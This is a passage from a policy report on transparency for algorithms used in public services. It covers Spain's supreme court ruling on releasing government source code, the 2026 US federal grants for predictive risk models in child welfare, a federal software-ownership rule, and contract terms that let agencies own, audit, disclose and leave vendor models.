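The Tribunal Supremo accepted the lower courts' finding that revealing the code would make weaknesses easier to exploit. But that is true of any program, so if the risk were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code from the government. The state had to weigh the danger in this case against the public's interest in checking who gets help, and the lower court had not done so. The court noted that the code contained no applicants' data, that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses in time to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 tracing app. It gave the request extra weight because no independent regulator was checking such programs.

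Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as covering any public algorithm that affects people's rights. Much of the reasoning is that broad, but the copyright reasoning relies on the state having written the program. A vendor has competitors and an investment to recover, so a Spanish court might give its copyright more weight. The judgment would also be less useful for a model trained on data, because a requester would need the weights as well as the code. If the state insists on confidentiality, Civio could check the code for errors without the public ever seeing it.

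Other agencies' responses will be a better measure of the ruling's reach. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio is preparing requests that cite the judgment, including requests for algorithms in social security and public employment services.

### The federal push for predictive models in 2026

In the United States, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is trying to spread the use of predictive models in child welfare. It made its case in an issue brief that lists accountability among the models' benefits. ACF's page for the brief dates it March 5, 2026, and mentions a roundtable in December 2025. An ACF press release from May 2026 wrongly dates both the brief and the roundtable a year earlier. StateScoop reported that ACF had held the roundtable "this month", and its listing dates that report to December 22, 2025.

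In the brief, ACF argues that most agencies still rely on manual tools with "minimal predictive accuracy". That is too harsh, because on a rough comparison, the mostly hand-filled tools that Zhu and colleagues reviewed ranked cases only somewhat less well than Allegheny's model. According to FREOPP, ACF also uses the brief to recognise concerns about bias, explainability and accountability. Route Fifty reports that ACF wants transparency about how the tools work.

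The Administration for Children and Families made little of this a condition of its grants. Its grant notice offered $400,000 to $600,000 each to ten state, territorial or tribal agencies for three-year projects. Applicants had to explain how they would meet the notice's aims for transparency and family involvement, but they did not have to use an interpretable model, own the model they used, or publish its target outcome, variables or error rates.

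Explainability appears once in the notice, in a list of ethical issues that an applicant's team should have experience with. The matching item in the scoring criteria includes transparency and accountability but omits explainability and bias mitigation. Reviewers could award up to 120 points. If they weighted the items within each category equally, those that mention transparency would be worth about 13 points, and about 9 of those would be for the team's past experience rather than its plans for this model. Applicants could earn 10 points just for joining, or promising to join, a federal initiative to recruit more foster homes.

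The notice is stricter about monitoring. Each agency must explain how it will recalibrate its model by "re-examining the relative weights of the variables", how it will set and check its thresholds, and when staff may override a score. An agency could hardly re-examine the weights unless it can see them or relies on a vendor that can. The wording also fits a regression much better than a random forest, although the notice doesn't rule out either.

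Another condition could make it harder to test for bias. ACF bars recipients from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, yet it asks for teams with experience in "equity considerations". A cautious agency might be unsure whether it may compare error rates for Black and white families. It could reasonably argue that it may, because the same section forbids discrimination and the agency can't detect discrimination without making the comparison. ACF could add a sentence to the conditions saying whether this comparison is allowed.

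In August 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced awards to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that ACF received 21 applications, and that Assistant Secretary Alex Adams stressed that the projects were for "decision support, not decision making". Some projects will help sort hotline calls, while others will deal with foster placements or paperwork. Indiana, for example, plans to use an algorithm to match foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Matching raises different questions from screening, because a bad match harms a child already in the state's care.

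Ohio's award is worth watching because its officials once told a requester that the records of their Eckerd pilot were proprietary. The grants require agencies to evaluate their projects and share the lessons, which should make it harder for Ohio to give that answer again. ACF also plans to follow the projects using data from its foster home initiative, whose main measure is the number of homes available for each child in care. That ratio could improve because an agency recruited more foster parents or because it left more children in danger, so it is weak evidence of whether a risk score works.

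### An ownership rule attached to other federal money

Adams told StateScoop that states need not wait for another round of grants, because ACF already pays half of certain costs. Federal matching money for state computer systems comes with a condition that the grant notice lacks. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *45 CFR 95.617*, a state's contracts must give it "all ownership rights" in software designed, developed or installed with the money, and in the documentation. Products that vendors sell to the general public at catalogue prices are exempt, but the government will not help pay for proprietary applications built specifically for the programmes the rule covers.

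The rule still appears in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations (*§ 95.617*), checked in February 2026. CMS (2020), the federal Medicaid agency, cites it in its policy on software ownership, so the rule also matters for home care. A neighbouring section gives federal officials access to a system "in all of its aspects", including its design and contractors' cost records.

A strict reading of the rule would keep a state from using matching funds for a secret hotline model, because vendors do not sell such models to the general public. But the rule dates from 1986 and does not mention trained models. A vendor could argue that weights are not software, or that a state which rents scores over the internet has installed nothing. The grants follow general federal rules instead, under which recipients can hold the copyright in what they develop and the federal government keeps a licence. A state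 that wants to own its model should therefore name the weights in the contract, whether it uses matching funds or grants.

### Contract terms that prevent secrecy and lock-in

Published model clauses cover most of what an agency needs, but no single set is complete. In March 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its clauses for buying high-risk AI. The clauses cover documentation, data, audits and explanations, but leave the parties to settle who owns the model. Canada's directive partly addresses this with rules on access to proprietary software. In April 2025 the US budget office issued memo M-25-22, which instructs federal agencies on how to avoid dependence on one vendor. States could borrow its terms.

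#### Ownership of the trained model

An agency can base the ownership terms in a vendor contract on the wording of the federal matching rule, adding the weights, the list of variables and the code that prepares the data. That code is easy to forget, but Allegheny's tool showed wrong scores because of faulty database queries, which nobody could have found by reading the weights.

Ownership would have helped New Hampshire, whose officials wanted to renew Eckerd's tool without competitive bids because it depended on Mindshare's software. The first contract would probably cost more, since a vendor that cannot resell its work must recover the whole cost from one customer. An agency can lower the price by letting the vendor reuse the model elsewhere, as long as the agency keeps the right to change, publish and transfer its own copy. The agency will also need someone to maintain the model, either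 on staff or under a separate contract.

#### Access to weights and data

If the vendor keeps ownership, an agency can still demand the access that the Canadian directive requires. Canadian federal departments that use proprietary software in these systems must obtain a copy of every released version and keep the right to test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. With a copy, Illinois could have tested Eckerd's claim that bad data was to blame, and Los Angeles could have looked for the cause of AURA's false alarms.

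The agency has to store the copies securely, and the vendor may ask for compensation if they leak. Training data are harder to obtain. The European clauses give an agency the rights to the data it supplies and let the vendor keep its own. If a vendor trained its model on another county's families, privacy law may prevent it from handing over those records. The agency could then ask for a description of the records and a test on its own past cases before paying for the model.

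#### The right to audit

Under the European clauses, the agency or an auditor it appoints can check whether the vendor is following the contract, and the vendor must cooperate. An agency buying a risk model should add terms that let the auditor submit altered cases, inspect the weights and publish the error rates. Otherwise the vendor can set the limits itself, as OpenAI did when it restricted outside investigators to seven questions.

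The main cost is the auditor's fee. Eppink put the cost of testing Idaho's formula at about $50,000, which would be about 8% of a $600,000 federal grant. A more complex model would probably cost more to test, and the agency would have to repeat some of the work after each major update.

#### Disclosure to courts and the public

The contract should require the vendor to produce the model in any court case about a person the model scored, under a protective order if the judge considers one necessary. The creator of TrueAllele could not have refused Billy Ray Johnson's lawyer access if the prosecutors had bought the program on those terms. Canada's directive reserves access for judicial proceedings but protects the software from unauthorised disclosure, which is a reasonable balance for most vendors.

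An agency also needs a list of what the vendor may not call confidential. The list should include the target outcome, the variables, the error rates and any evaluation the agency carries out itself, such as Ohio's assessment of its pilot. For fraud detection, it could leave out some variables.

This term is the most likely to drive a vendor away. The owner of the Supports Intensity Scale stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled against keeping the scale's manual secret. An agency should include the term in its call for bids, so it learns which vendors will refuse before it depends on one.

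#### Notice of updates

In M-25-22, the budget office suggests requiring vendors to give notice before they add new AI features to a product. For a risk model, the notice should include test results. The vendor could score the same thousand old reports with the current and new versions, and tell the agency how many families would cross the threshold for an investigation under each. The agency would then decide whether to accept the change, instead of discovering it through a rise in investigations.

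Dated notices would also produce the public list of versions that even Allegheny lacks. The drawback is that they would delay changes, so a vendor that finds an urgent fault should be able to correct it immediately and run the comparison afterwards.

#### A way out

M-25-22 also tells agencies to seek clear prices, data and models that they can move to another supplier, and the vendor's help with the handover. Social service agencies have an extra reason to plan for the end of a contract, because a family may challenge a decision after the vendor has gone. The vendor should leave behind every past score, the data that went into it, and a working copy of each version of the model. Storing this costs money and creates a privacy risk, so the agency should set a deletion date that leaves time for appeals. It should also fix the price of the handover in the original contract, while vendors are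 still competing for the work.

An agency can usually drop a system at the lowest cost during a pilot. Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Modernizing child welfare data systems to improve transparency and accountability* recommends breaking large technology projects into smaller phases, setting clear goals for each and testing systems with caseworkers. Los Angeles was able to drop AURA because it compared the scores with real outcomes during a pilot. A contract could set the required precision and share of cases caught in advance, and make payment for the next phase depend on meeting them in a similar test.

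A small agency may struggle to get all these terms from a vendor on its own. The ten agencies with federal grants have a better chance, because the Administration for Children and Families requires them to meet online every month and expects them to negotiate final agreements with their partners after the award. They could agree on a common contract and publish it for other agencies to copy.
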